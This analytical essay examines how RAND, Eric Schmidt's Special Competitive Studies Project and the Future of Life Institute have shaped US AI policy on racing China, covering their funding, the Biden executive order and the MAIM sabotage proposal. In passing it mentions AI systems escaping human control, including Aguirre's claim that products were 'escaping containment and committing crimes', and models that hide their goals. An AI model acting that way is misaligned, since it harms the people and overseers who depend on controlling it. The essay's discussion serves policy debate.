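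A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training. The researchers identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which were feasible for attackers ranging from amateurs to the best-equipped state agencies. They then defined five levels of security, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker. The highest level would have to stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. They concluded that AI companies could not yet reach that level and would probably need the government's help to do so.

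China is an obvious candidate for that class of attacker. If its agents can copy an American model, the United States could quickly lose a lead it spent heavily to build. People who want to win a race therefore have good reason to protect the weights, as does anyone who shares Danzig's fear of powerful technology spreading to careless owners. Both groups can support better security without settling whether there should be a race.

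RAND also tested whether AI helps people plan biological attacks. In a study published in January 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest asked small teams to play terrorists planning such an attack. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Experts judged how workable the plans were, and their ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The study used models from 2023, so it can't show what later systems could do, and it had so few teams that it could easily have missed a modest effect.

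The study has little to do with rivalry with China, because the attackers it considered were small groups that might use a model from any country. An American lead would offer limited protection against them, and both governments would have an interest in preventing misuse. The study is also useful evidence about RAND's independence from its funder. Open Philanthropy was funding RAND because it feared AI's dangers, and RAND published a fairly reassuring finding on one of the most frightening of them.

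RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (August 2025) addresses US–China rivalry in the context of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work. It grants that AGI could change the balance of power or produce "wonder weapons", and that both governments think very badly of each other. But it argues for cooperation because neither wants a war by miscalculation, and neither could cope alone with an AI system that sets off a crisis by itself or a terrorist with a new weapon. As a precedent, it cites the two countries' November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It recommends careful engagement on specific issues while competition continues.

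This is close to what Danzig wanted in 2018. It also fits Open Philanthropy's original reasons for funding CSET better than most of CSET's work on chips does. But one agreement about nuclear weapons is a weak precedent, because it left both countries free to build whatever AI they liked.

RAND's other AI research also serves both competition and cooperation. The job advertisement lists work on verifying international agreements, which could make mutual restraint easier, and on energy production for AI, which could help the United States build data centers faster. It also lists work on preventing the creation of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Oliver Guest and Kevin Wei compared Chinese and American approaches to AI governance in a December 2024 report listed in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation*.

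### The dispute over Biden's executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the safe and secure development of AI. Section 4 required companies developing powerful "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training and safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

In December 2023, Politico published an article by Brendan Bordelon on RAND's part in the order. A later letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), recounts the article's main claims. Bordelon reported that a senior information scientist and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. Matheny had said, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help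 as initial recommendations for some provisions. "Initial recommendations" suggests a smaller role than substantial drafts of the order's most demanding section, though the accounts may differ mostly in emphasis, since a recommendation can come as a draft.

Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, added that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, less than six weeks before the signing. Alstott may have persuaded the White House, but he had worked there himself and may have recommended things his former colleagues already planned to do.

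Cruz's letter correctly states that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, but other parts of it are less reliable. Cruz considered the order part of a campaign of censorship. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although its main donors had only invested in Anthropic. He also wrote that Matheny belonged to the trust that oversees Anthropic, citing an announcement from September 2023, but Matheny had stepped down that December.

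House members had a related complaint about research money. The order's safety work fell partly to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, and its new AI Safety Institute. On December 14, 2023, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to NIST's director with four other members from both parties. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they wanted details of how the institute's funding would work and be overseen.

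*Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, presented the letter as a call for diligence in funding AI safety research. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected the letter to RAND and reported that the committee worried about how research from such groups might influence NIST. Politico published its article a day after the letter, so the members weren't reacting to the article's publication. Their bipartisan complaint about how a new agency chose its researchers is easier to believe than the claim that donors were secretly writing the rules.

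RAND defends its research in general as free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever pays for it. RAND's *Philanthropically Supported Research* adds that findings rest on data and evidence and don't necessarily reflect donors' preferences. The biological study partly supports this. But a donor can affect policy without changing any findings, by paying for a team with the time and contacts to draft provisions when the White House wants them.

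Open Philanthropy's gifts probably helped RAND do that, since their stated purpose was to inform policymakers about emerging technology. The gift descriptions don't mention the executive order, and the published accounts don't show that Open Philanthropy asked for Section 4 or saw it in advance. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, though generally critical, similarly concedes that Matheny's and Ben Buchanan's ties to CSET while in government don't mean the center or its donors dictated their opinions.

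### RAND's AI work in 2026

In late 2025, RAND formed the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) by merging the Technology and Security Policy Center with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats and the security of AI systems. The two centers had grown to about 75 full-time staff in less than three years. Nevo, lead author of the study on model weights, is CAST's founding director. According to RAND's *Staff*, Bill Zito leads CAST's work on AI policy, Erich Devendorf its work on AI security, and Henry Willis its work on biological risk. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) describes CAST's field as the intersection of emerging technologies and national security.

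CAST belongs to a division called Global and Emerging Risks, which also studies climate change and "intensified strategic competition". Its former head, Jim Mitre, became RAND's chief research officer in January 2026 and now sets priorities for all its research in the United States, according to RAND (2026). Mitre co-wrote the 2025 work on AGI and national security that the paper on cooperation with China built on, so someone who takes AGI seriously now has a say over far more than the AI budget. Matan Chorev, a foreign policy specialist who had joined only a year earlier, took over the division in March, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026).

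Open Philanthropy's money for Canary should last until about September 2028. The money supports a named project, so it depends less on Matheny remaining president than the earlier gifts did.

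## Eric Schmidt and the Special Competitive Studies Project

Eric Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), funded it through a family foundation and became its chair, whereas Open Philanthropy funded think tanks that other people ran. SCSP opened in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2021, soon after the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence finished its work.

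### From the commission to SCSP

In SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), Schmidt traced his interest to government service. Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, had put him on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board in 2016, and Congress later asked him to chair the commission. The two jobs convinced him that the country had to "think, organize and compete in significantly new ways". By his own account, he formed this view in government service, before he began paying to influence policy in Washington.

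In the commission's interim report of November 2019, Schmidt and his vice chairman, Robert Work, wrote that AI "cannot be separated from emerging strategic competition with China", as quoted in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*, an April 2024 investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project. Congress later passed many of the commission's recommendations, according to Ylli Bajraktari's submission to a Senate forum on AI, *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*. Bajraktari had been the commission's executive director and now runs SCSP, which he described as continuing the commission's mission.

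Schmidt and Bajraktari founded SCSP at the urging of Henry Kissinger, the former Secretary of State, and modeled it on a project that Kissinger had led for Nelson Rockefeller. The Rockefeller Special Studies Project, launched in 1956, brought prominent thinkers together to plan for the Cold War. The Tech Transparency Project quotes Bajraktari as saying that Schmidt and Kissinger liked its "focus on a competitor". An organization with that model has already settled one of the main questions about China, whether to treat it as a competitor, before its research begins. It may debate how to compete, but it's unlikely to conclude that the rivalry is a mistake.

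### Money, board and staff

SCSP calls itself a private foundation and a subsidiary of another one, the "Schmidt Innovation Fund", whose full name is the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. The fund's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), its tax return for 2021, lists SCSP as one of the fund's own charitable activities, at a cost of $2,046,073. The fund also paid Bajraktari's salary itself. At least in its first months, SCSP was a program inside the donor's foundation, so there was no grant agreement and no separate grantee to persuade.

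SCSP spent far more in its first full year. Granted AI, a database of grants, lists its expenses as $13.4 million without naming the year. The year was probably 2022, because the salaries on the same page match that year's, and Cause IQ's *Program areas at The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* has the same program descriptions beside the 2022 accounts. The $13.4 million would be about 7% of the fund's expenses and somewhat more than the $11 million a year that CSET received from its first Open Philanthropy grant.

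SCSP's later budget is harder to find because the summaries in ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* don't separate SCSP from the fund's other programs. The fund's 2023 return gives Bajraktari's pay only through May. The 2024 return lists him as SCSP's chief executive with no pay, although the fund still paid SCSP's executive vice president $418,971. Some of SCSP's costs may have moved to another body.

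SCSP can still publish nonpartisan analysis and advise a congressional committee at its written request under the strict lobbying rules for private foundations. SCSP employs two senior directors of government affairs, so it has to stay within those exceptions. The fund stated in its 2021 return that it had not tried to influence legislation.

When SCSP opened, its bipartisan board had four members besides Schmidt. Work and Michèle Flournoy had held senior posts at the Pentagon, Nadia Schadlow had been a deputy national security adviser, and Mac Thornberry had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. SCSP now calls the four a board of advisors. Eric and Wendy Schmidt are directors of the parent fund, so they presumably keep final control.

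Of the 23 staff members SCSP listed below Bajraktari in December 2025, 14 had also worked at the commission. David Lin, who had not, came from 12 years at the State Department and the CIA, where he worked mostly on China and technology. Rama Elluru had worked on responsible AI at the commission, but none of the biographies mentions technical research on AI safety. SCSP's current and former outside advisers include Condoleezza Rice, another former Secretary of State, and Ben Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital partner.

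### The argument for competing

Bajraktari bases his case on what he calls "innovation power", the ability to invent, adopt and integrate new technologies. A country with more of it gets a stronger economy and military from the same discoveries. When he wrote, the United States had nearly all the leading generative AI models. But he warned the senators not to take that lead for granted, because China's government had made its ambitions clear and was organizing its research and industry to pursue them.

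In *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, Schmidt (2022) argued that the United States could not live comfortably in second place because it would depend on the winner. Search engines, social networks and similar services become more useful as more people join, so a few of them end up with most of the users, and most countries come to depend on services built abroad. AI increases their reach. If the winners were Chinese, a foreign government could influence what Americans read, or threaten during a crisis to cut off a service that American industry needed.

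SCSP made the case at length in *Vision for Competitiveness*, a strategy it published in May 2024. It modeled the strategy on NSC-68, a secret 1950 paper that set out the American approach to the Cold War. SCSP rejected both continuing with partial competition and withdrawing from the world, and called for the United States and its allies to mobilize their technology, economies and armed forces. It expected other countries to try to build AGI first and thought the years from 2025 to 2030 would be decisive.

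SCSP saw little reassurance in China's aging population, youth unemployment and nervous investors, because a declining power might take more risks. That is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to test, because both a rising China and a declining one count as reasons to compete harder.

The same reasoning applies to safety. If American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, dangerous systems will still be built, and a less accountable government will control them. In 2023, many researchers proposed a six-month pause on large AI models. Schmidt opposed it because he thought it would "simply benefit China". This in effect assumes that China will race whatever the United States does, and under that assumption racing is the better choice in the illustrative payoff table given earlier.

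His argument depends on that assumption, which he has sometimes defended carelessly. In December 2021 he suggested waiting "until something bad happens" before regulating AI, and added that China wasn't stopping anything because of regulation. Binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms took effect the following March. They show that Beijing was willing to limit its own technology companies, though not that it would slow down for safety's sake, since the rules dealt largely with consumer protection and political control.

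### What SCSP wants from the government

Most of SCSP's recommendations would increase what the government spends and builds. Bajraktari asked Congress for $32 billion for non-defense AI research, a figure he took from the commission. He also asked for full funding of the science programs in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the law that subsidized American chip factories. He wanted a national research resource to give academics and students the data and computing power that only a few companies can afford.

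On chips, SCSP's 2024 strategy supported further efforts to limit China's rise in sensitive industries. It also supported research into new kinds of computing, including quantum machines, that could outlast the current way of improving chips. On energy, it favored fusion. When Schmidt testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025, he was more concerned with the next few years. He said data centers would need another 29 gigawatts of power by 2027 and 67 more by 2030, and that a typical American nuclear plant produces about one gigawatt. He wanted energy quickly from every source, renewable or not. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, also treated electricity as necessary for winning the AI race.

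SCSP also wants more foreign talent, and Bajraktari asked for a higher cap on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled workers from abroad. He proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the Vice President, to write a national technology strategy. He also proposed an office of analysts to track what other countries were doing.

Defense and intelligence are prominent in SCSP's recent work. It advised the second Trump administration to give the Pentagon a budget for AI, software and automation outside the annual cycle, according to Defense Daily's *Eric Schmidt-Backed Foundation Advises New Tech Innovation Budget for DoD*. Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)* includes a short list of reports, which cover the fusion supply chain, robotics, electric cars, China's challenge in space and the use of AI in espionage, but not AI safety.

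SCSP's Bajraktari wanted existing regulators to handle AI sector by sector and to concentrate on uses with large consequences, good or bad. He thought a central authority could fill the gaps in the longer term. In its 2024 strategy, SCSP called for investment to counter misuse and misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend. It also warned that nobody can take back a model after releasing it openly. But because of the rivalry with China, SCSP insisted that discussion of AGI should not be mainly about the risks.

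This is the competition-first view in the strict sense. Rules on how people use AI would do little about a model that is stolen or escapes control before anyone uses it. Section 4 of Biden's executive order came closer to addressing this problem by requiring reports on training and safety tests. SCSP also doesn't say how much of an American lead it would give up to make a system safer, a question Danzig thought nobody could answer reliably.

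### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt's own writing emphasizes restraint more than SCSP's program does. In his 2022 essay, he urged rivals to explore limits on destabilizing military AI, or at least to take confidence-building steps. He wanted talks with China and Russia about what each side was doing, and a commitment from other countries that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. He also explained why limiting military AI would be harder than nuclear arms control. Inspectors can count warheads, but anyone can copy a trained AI system, and no present technology can reliably verify that a country doesn't have one.

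Schmidt returned to the problem in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The three expected the United States and China to go on competing over chips, drones and the use of AI in the economy, and they wanted to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. But they thought a country that tried to build superintelligence alone would give its rivals a strong reason to intervene. If it succeeded, it might dominate all the others, and if the system's makers lost control of it, the result could be a catastrophe for everyone.

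They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In this standoff, each government spies on the other's leading AI projects. If a project looks like a bid for dominance, the rival can sabotage its training with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, attack power plants or the data centers themselves. The attacker has the advantage because big data centers are hard to hide and protect. A government that expects such attacks has little reason to seek dominance. To reduce the danger of a wider war, the three proposed that governments make their likely responses known and that companies build data centers far from cities.

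"Superintelligence Strategy", a paper Schmidt co-wrote, opposed an American crash program. A congressional advisory commission had recommended one in November 2024, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The paper argued that such a project would be too large to keep secret, and that China might sabotage it or start its own rather than wait for it to finish. This position is hard to reconcile with SCSP's strategy from the year before the paper, which called for a collective national effort to win the race to AGI. Someone could support both by distinguishing AGI from superintelligence, but that distinction would be hard to maintain if AGI helped to build superintelligence.

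In the payoff example, sabotage can replace inspection if it succeeds about as often as inspectors would have to catch violations. If superintelligence brings lasting dominance, as Schmidt and his co-authors think it could, sabotage must therefore work nearly every time. A larger payoff also makes the rival more willing to attack, so the threat becomes more believable, though not necessarily more effective.

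Critics, including researchers at RAND, doubted that a government could know when to strike. A missile launch is a single event, but AI improves gradually, and a company buying chips to serve its customers may look much like one preparing a final push. A government may therefore attack too late, or attack too early and start a war over an ordinary commercial product.

Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered that deterrence has often worked without an exact line, because a government unsure how far it can go has reason to stop short. They also thought intelligence agencies could learn a good deal about AI projects. Their reply is convincing for a single huge, obvious project, as the crash program would have been. It is weaker when several private companies advance in small steps, each with a commercial reason to take the next one, because both governments may fail to recognize when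 they need to decide whether to act.

### Is Schmidt a safety funder?

Schmidt also funds AI safety research through Schmidt Sciences, a subsidiary of the same fund that created SCSP. That fund gave $1 million in 2023 for the AI Safety Fund associated with the Frontier Model Forum, according to Granted AI. In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for more than two dozen projects in the science of AI safety. It has since offered the grants for trustworthy AI described earlier, and some of the AI2050 fellows also work on safety.

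The fund has spent much more on developing AI and applying it to science than on safety. In 2023 it gave $11 million to Kyutai, a Paris laboratory that does open-source AI research, and $9.2 million to FutureHouse, which uses machine learning to speed up biology. It gave them another $10.4 million and $10 million in 2024, according to Granted AI. The two organizations received about $40 million in total over the two years. A fair count of the safety money would include smaller university grants, some of which probably don't mention safety in their titles.

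Schmidt is a safety funder in the sense that he pays scientists to study how AI systems fail and how to prevent it. His policy funding, however, has gone to work on competition with China. The two are compatible because technical research can make American systems safer without requiring American companies to slow down. His research grants are therefore not evidence that he supports restrictions on development, nor are SCSP's reports evidence that he thinks the risks are imaginary.

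### Investments and conflicts of interest

The Tech Transparency Project found in the Schmidt fund's tax filings that the fund put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder Ltd in 2019, while Schmidt chaired the commission. Gaoling Feeder passes money to a fund run by Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. Hillhouse had set up a $150 million AI fund with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and had led an investment in Yitu, whose facial recognition software Chinese police use. In 2021, the commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" and cited it as an example of the competition the West faced. At the time of the Tech Transparency Project's investigation, the Schmidt fund's latest tax filing still showed a position worth more than $16 million.

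The group also obtained emails about Schmidt's trip to China in November 2019. An employee of Schmidt Futures had asked the commission's staff to suggest people he could meet "in a personal capacity", and a research director there replied that they would be "happy to help out". Federal ethics rules bar officials from having subordinates do personal work on official time. The emails don't include any recommendations from the staff, and the Tech Transparency Project claimed only that the request might have broken the rules. In Beijing, Schmidt met investors in Chinese AI as well as Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. According to a Chinese summary of that meeting, he told her that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and let it develop AI.

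SCSP declined to comment on the findings, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

The investigation goes too far in suggesting that Chinese AI companies may be indirectly funding SCSP. The Hillhouse investment was less than 3% of the Schmidt fund's assets in 2019, and most of the fund's revenue that year came from contributions. The investment is also a poor explanation for Schmidt's warnings about China, since an owner of Chinese technology shares stands to lose from American restrictions. But the investment does damage his credibility, because he was urging the government to treat Chinese AI as a threat while his foundation stood to profit from it.

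His American investments are the more serious conflict, because SCSP's recommendations could make them more valuable. In the *Witness Disclosure Requirement* form he signed before testifying to a House committee in May 2023, Schmidt listed roles as a director, officer or adviser at several companies, including Rebellion Defense, which sells software to the military. He also disclosed that he held some investments passively through funds that others managed. That description would cover a stake like the one in Hillhouse, which he didn't name. The Tech Transparency Project reported in *Working the Refs* that he was a main backer of a program that had placed at least 24 fellows in government posts, many in areas that matched his financial interests.

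Financial and sincere motives are hard to separate here, because someone who believes AI will decide the contest with China would naturally invest in American AI companies and ask the government to buy their products.

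## The Future of Life Institute and its opposition to an AI race

An open letter by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for the six-month pause that Schmidt opposed in 2023. Like Schmidt, FLI's leaders believe the United States and China might race to build superintelligence, but they think both countries would lose because neither knows how to control it.

Until 2021, FLI had very little money to argue this in public. It raised about $482,000 in 2020, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, and a $176,000 grant from Open Philanthropy probably made up more than a third of that.

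### Buterin's Shiba Inu coins

In 2021, the creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu sent Vitalik Buterin half of all their coins as a publicity stunt. In May he gave some of those coins to FLI. Bordelon (2024) reported in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* that FLI valued the gift at €603 million in a filing with the European Union, and that its spokesman, Ben Cumming, put the final value at $665.8 million.

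Buterin later gave a lower figure of about $500 million, writing in March 2026, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*. He wrote that he had expected FLI to be able to sell only $10 million to $25 million worth of the coins. His low guess was reasonable, because selling a huge holding of a joke currency is likely to push the price down.

The tax filings suggest that both men were about right. Charities normally record donated property at its market value when they receive it, and ProPublica lists $670.5 million in contributions to FLI for 2021. FLI reported a loss of $123.6 million on assets it sold that year, presumably because the coins sold for less than they were worth in May. Subtracting that loss from Cumming's figure leaves about $542 million, slightly more than Buterin's round number.

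FLI lost another $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. The two losses total about $274 million, more than six times what FLI gave in grants from 2023 to 2025.

### How the gift became an endowment

FLI kept little of the money under its own name. It gave away $372.7 million in 2022, and its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million. The largest known recipient was the Lightcone Foundation, a new organization in Nevada. Lightcone's tax return, reproduced by the database Siviq, shows that it received $162.6 million from related organizations in 2022. *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in Kindora's database, lists the same payment to the dollar but dates it to 2025, which must be a mistake because FLI's grants that year totaled $26.7 million.

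Kindora also gives 2025 as the date of a $25 million grant to establish the Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organizations. Cause IQ gives 2022 as the foundation's first year, so this grant almost certainly dates from 2022 too.

These two transfers account for about half of the $372.7 million, and Kindora lists no other grant large enough to account for the rest. Cumming told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of Buterin's gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets. Much of the missing sum is probably in a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity, which legally owns the money but usually follows the donor's advice about where to send it.

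FLI gets its budget from Lightcone, a foundation that FLI's leaders also run. Lightcone's officers in 2022 were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who was then FLI's president; Anthony Aguirre, its executive director; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, its treasurer. Jaan Tallinn was the other director, and all four sat on FLI's board. Lightcone had no employees and ended that year with $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities. In 2025 it gave FLI $45.2 million, so it must be the single donor that provided 99% of FLI's revenue.

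The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that Buterin attached no conditions to his gift and has no formal or informal role in the institute's decisions. He therefore has far less influence over FLI than Open Philanthropy had over RAND, which had to hope for another installment every few months.

Charities that want an endowment to last often spend about 5% of it a year. Lightcone's payment to FLI in 2025 equaled 31% of Lightcone's holdings at the end of 2022. Unless investment returns were extremely high or the donor-advised fund is replenishing the capital, FLI is spending it down. That would be sensible for people who think the most important years for AI are close.

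FLI's spending rose slowly and then jumped, as the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* and its accounts for 2025 show.

| Millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| All spending | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

FLI's rule against accepting money from governments and AI companies explicitly covers Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Musk funded FLI's first research grants soon after it was founded. The rule doesn't prevent directors from investing in AI companies. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he votes on FLI's board under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

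### What FLI has funded

FLI first used Buterin's money for a $25 million grants program, which it announced in 2021 and planned to run for several years. One of the program's four aims was to reduce the risk of human extinction directly, for example by making powerful AI serve human interests. The other three concerned cooperation between countries: avoiding things that damage it, supporting things that improve it, and developing shared hopes for the future that would give countries a reason to cooperate. FLI listed an arms race in autonomous weapons and "media-bias-fueled hyper-nationalism" among the things to avoid. It said that technology is "not a zero-sum game" and that humanity would probably flourish or fail together. FLI therefore opposed a race more than a year before its best-known campaign, the pause letter of March 2023.

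The announcement also addressed the likely objection that banning a dangerous technology is naive. It noted that several countries had biological weapons programs around 1970 and that international law now forbids such weapons. The precedent is encouraging, though AI has far more commercial value than biological weapons did.

FLI's early grants included $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for work in support of FLI's mission, $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation for "truth-finding tools", and $120,000 to The Future Society for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act. Kindora dates all three to 2024, but they total nearly twice FLI's audited grants for that year. The total fits much better with 2021, when FLI's expenses were $16.1 million, according to Intellispect.

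FLI's 2024 tax return, also on Siviq, lists more recent grants. FLI gave $1.5 million in general support to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects global risk. Another $620,000 paid for university research on the consequences of nuclear war. FLI also gave $2.5 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to recipients including Encode, a youth advocacy organization, and the Elders, a group of former world leaders.

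FLI has spent little on its interest in international institutions. It invited proposals for how global AI bodies might be designed, and in 2024 it gave $15,000 each to two American organizations, Legal Priorities and Metagov, for research on the subject. It also invited work on how AI could concentrate power in a few hands. Of the FLI programs Kindora names, only the fellowships for doctoral students working on US–China AI governance mention China. FLI has funded nothing on the scale of CSET's research on Chinese technology. Its leaders' case against racing depends much more on whether anyone can control superintelligence than on what China is doing.

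### Why Tegmark expects both sides to lose

Tegmark (2024) made that case at length in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, soon after Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should get ahead in AI and then bargain from strength. Tegmark called this the "entente" strategy and named RAND as another supporter. He thought it would virtually guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would then neglect safety.

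He distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from what he called a suicide race, which everyone loses as soon as anyone finishes. He considered the race to AGI a suicide race because he thought people would learn to build AGI before they learned to control it. If an American company builds a system that nobody can control, the system may overthrow the American government as readily as the Chinese one.

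Tegmark gave several reasons for expecting control to come too late. Companies mostly train their models not to say harmful things, and he compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Researchers can't properly measure or even define the goals of a language model. He also expected the first AGI to be a language model connected to memory, databases and other software, and thought research on controlling such systems had barely begun.

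Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He didn't believe that a company might have a plan but need to hide it from competitors, because a company that lost the race would still prefer its rival's AGI to be under control. His argument works well against a company that takes the danger seriously and thinks it might lose. But a company that is sure of winning, or whose plan would reveal how its models work, could still have a reason for secrecy.

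In the payoff example used earlier, whether the United States should race depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose a race ends in loss of control with probability *q*, in which case everyone gets 0. If China holds back, racing is worth 10(1 − *q*) to the United States and restraint is worth 8, so restraint is better once *q* is above 20%. Someone who thinks the winner would dominate permanently, and so replaces the 10 with 100, should hold back only if *q* is above 92%. Two people can therefore agree that a race is very dangerous and still disagree about whether to race, because they value winning differently.

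If China is already racing, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2(1 − *q*) by racing, so racing is better unless disaster is certain. A large *q* removes the incentive to race against a country that holds back, but it doesn't give either country a reason to stop while the other races. Tegmark's argument works best if both governments believe it and each knows that the other does.

A reader who replied to the essay thought the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger. That seems right. Amodei and Tegmark both think AI could escape human control, but Amodei expects his side to prevent it and fears what an authoritarian government would do with a lead.

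The dispute also divides people who work on AI safety. Tegmark has described one camp as wanting to "race to superintelligence safely" because they think somebody will build it anyway and want it to be their own side. Several of Open Philanthropy's grantees would probably object to that description, since one can want better security at American laboratories without wanting a race.

### The case for "tool AI"

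Tegmark would instead build "tool AI", which he defined as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish particular goals. His examples included medical research and self-driving cars. He also counted today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. A country that followed his advice could go "full steam ahead" with all of these, so he doesn't object to competition in most of what companies now sell.

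He wanted each government to set binding safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, with stricter standards for riskier products. He noted that a jet engine must have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing in an hour, and a nuclear reactor less than a 0.0001% chance of melting down in a year. The makers of AGI would have to offer a similar guarantee, and because the technology is so dangerous, the standard would apply to development as well as sale.

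Engineers can estimate how often an engine fails by running many engines for a long time. Nobody has a comparable way to test a system more intelligent than its testers, so the standard would in practice ban AGI until researchers made a major discovery. Tegmark accepted this and thought beneficial AGI was worth waiting another couple of decades for.

Under his plan, the United States and China would each begin by restraining their own companies out of self-interest, without first negotiating a treaty. They would then harmonize their standards and together pressure other countries to adopt them. This avoids years of negotiation before anyone acts, but it requires each government to trust that the other is enforcing its own rules. China's leaders have good reasons to fear a machine they can't control, but they might doubt that one is possible or think their own engineers could control it.

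The definition of a tool also becomes less useful as AI improves. The definition depends on whether people can control a system, and regulators may learn that they can't only after an accident. In September 2026 Aguirre, by then FLI's president and chief executive, said that AI companies had already lost control of their products, which were "escaping containment and committing crimes". If he is right, some existing systems don't qualify as tools.

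### What FLI asks of Washington

FLI has called on governments to license the development of advanced AI. Tegmark argued for safety rules at a Senate forum in 2023, and FLI spent $180,000 lobbying Congress that year. Its lobbying fees rose to about $278,000 in 2024. Cumming said FLI's status as a charity limits its lobbying to $1 million a year. FLI can spend much more on public campaigns, and in 2024 it paid the communications firm Bryson Gillette $1.1 million.

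Tallinn explained the move toward politics on a podcast in November 2023. He said that for about a decade he had supported people who were "doing AI companies' homework" by researching safety. He had concluded that their results would come too late, and that he should put his effort into regulation, educating lawmakers and perhaps hiring lobbyists.

FLI's work on chips has been technical as well as political. Its best-paid contractor in 2024 was Mithril Security, which received $1.45 million for research and development on "compute security", the protection of the hardware that runs AI. Such research could help governments check how other countries use their chips, as an agreement with China would require. It could also make export controls easier to enforce, so people who want the US to stay ahead in AI might value it just as much.

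FLI also appeals to national security. Tegmark began *The Hopium Wars* by claiming that the entente strategy was "against US national security interests", and he recommended tool AI as better for American security. An official who cares little about cooperation for its own sake could oppose the race for this reason. RAND's 2025 paper on conflict and cooperation with China makes a similar but milder appeal.

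### The campaigns, 2023–2026

FLI's letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop developing more powerful models for six months. Its signatories included Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter started a debate in Washington and London, but no major company paused. Musk was meanwhile starting his own AI company, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. The letter asked each company to give up an advantage and hope that its rivals would do the same, so its failure is unsurprising.

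In October 2025 FLI sought government action with a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, and Prince Harry. FLI also recruited Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two conservative commentators with an audience among President Trump's supporters. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, gave the statement some authority on defense. Its preamble listed national security among the things at risk.

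Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The 30-word text doesn't mention China or a treaty. That omission must have made it easier for both Bannon and Rice to sign, and it left open how a prohibition would bind anyone outside the United States.

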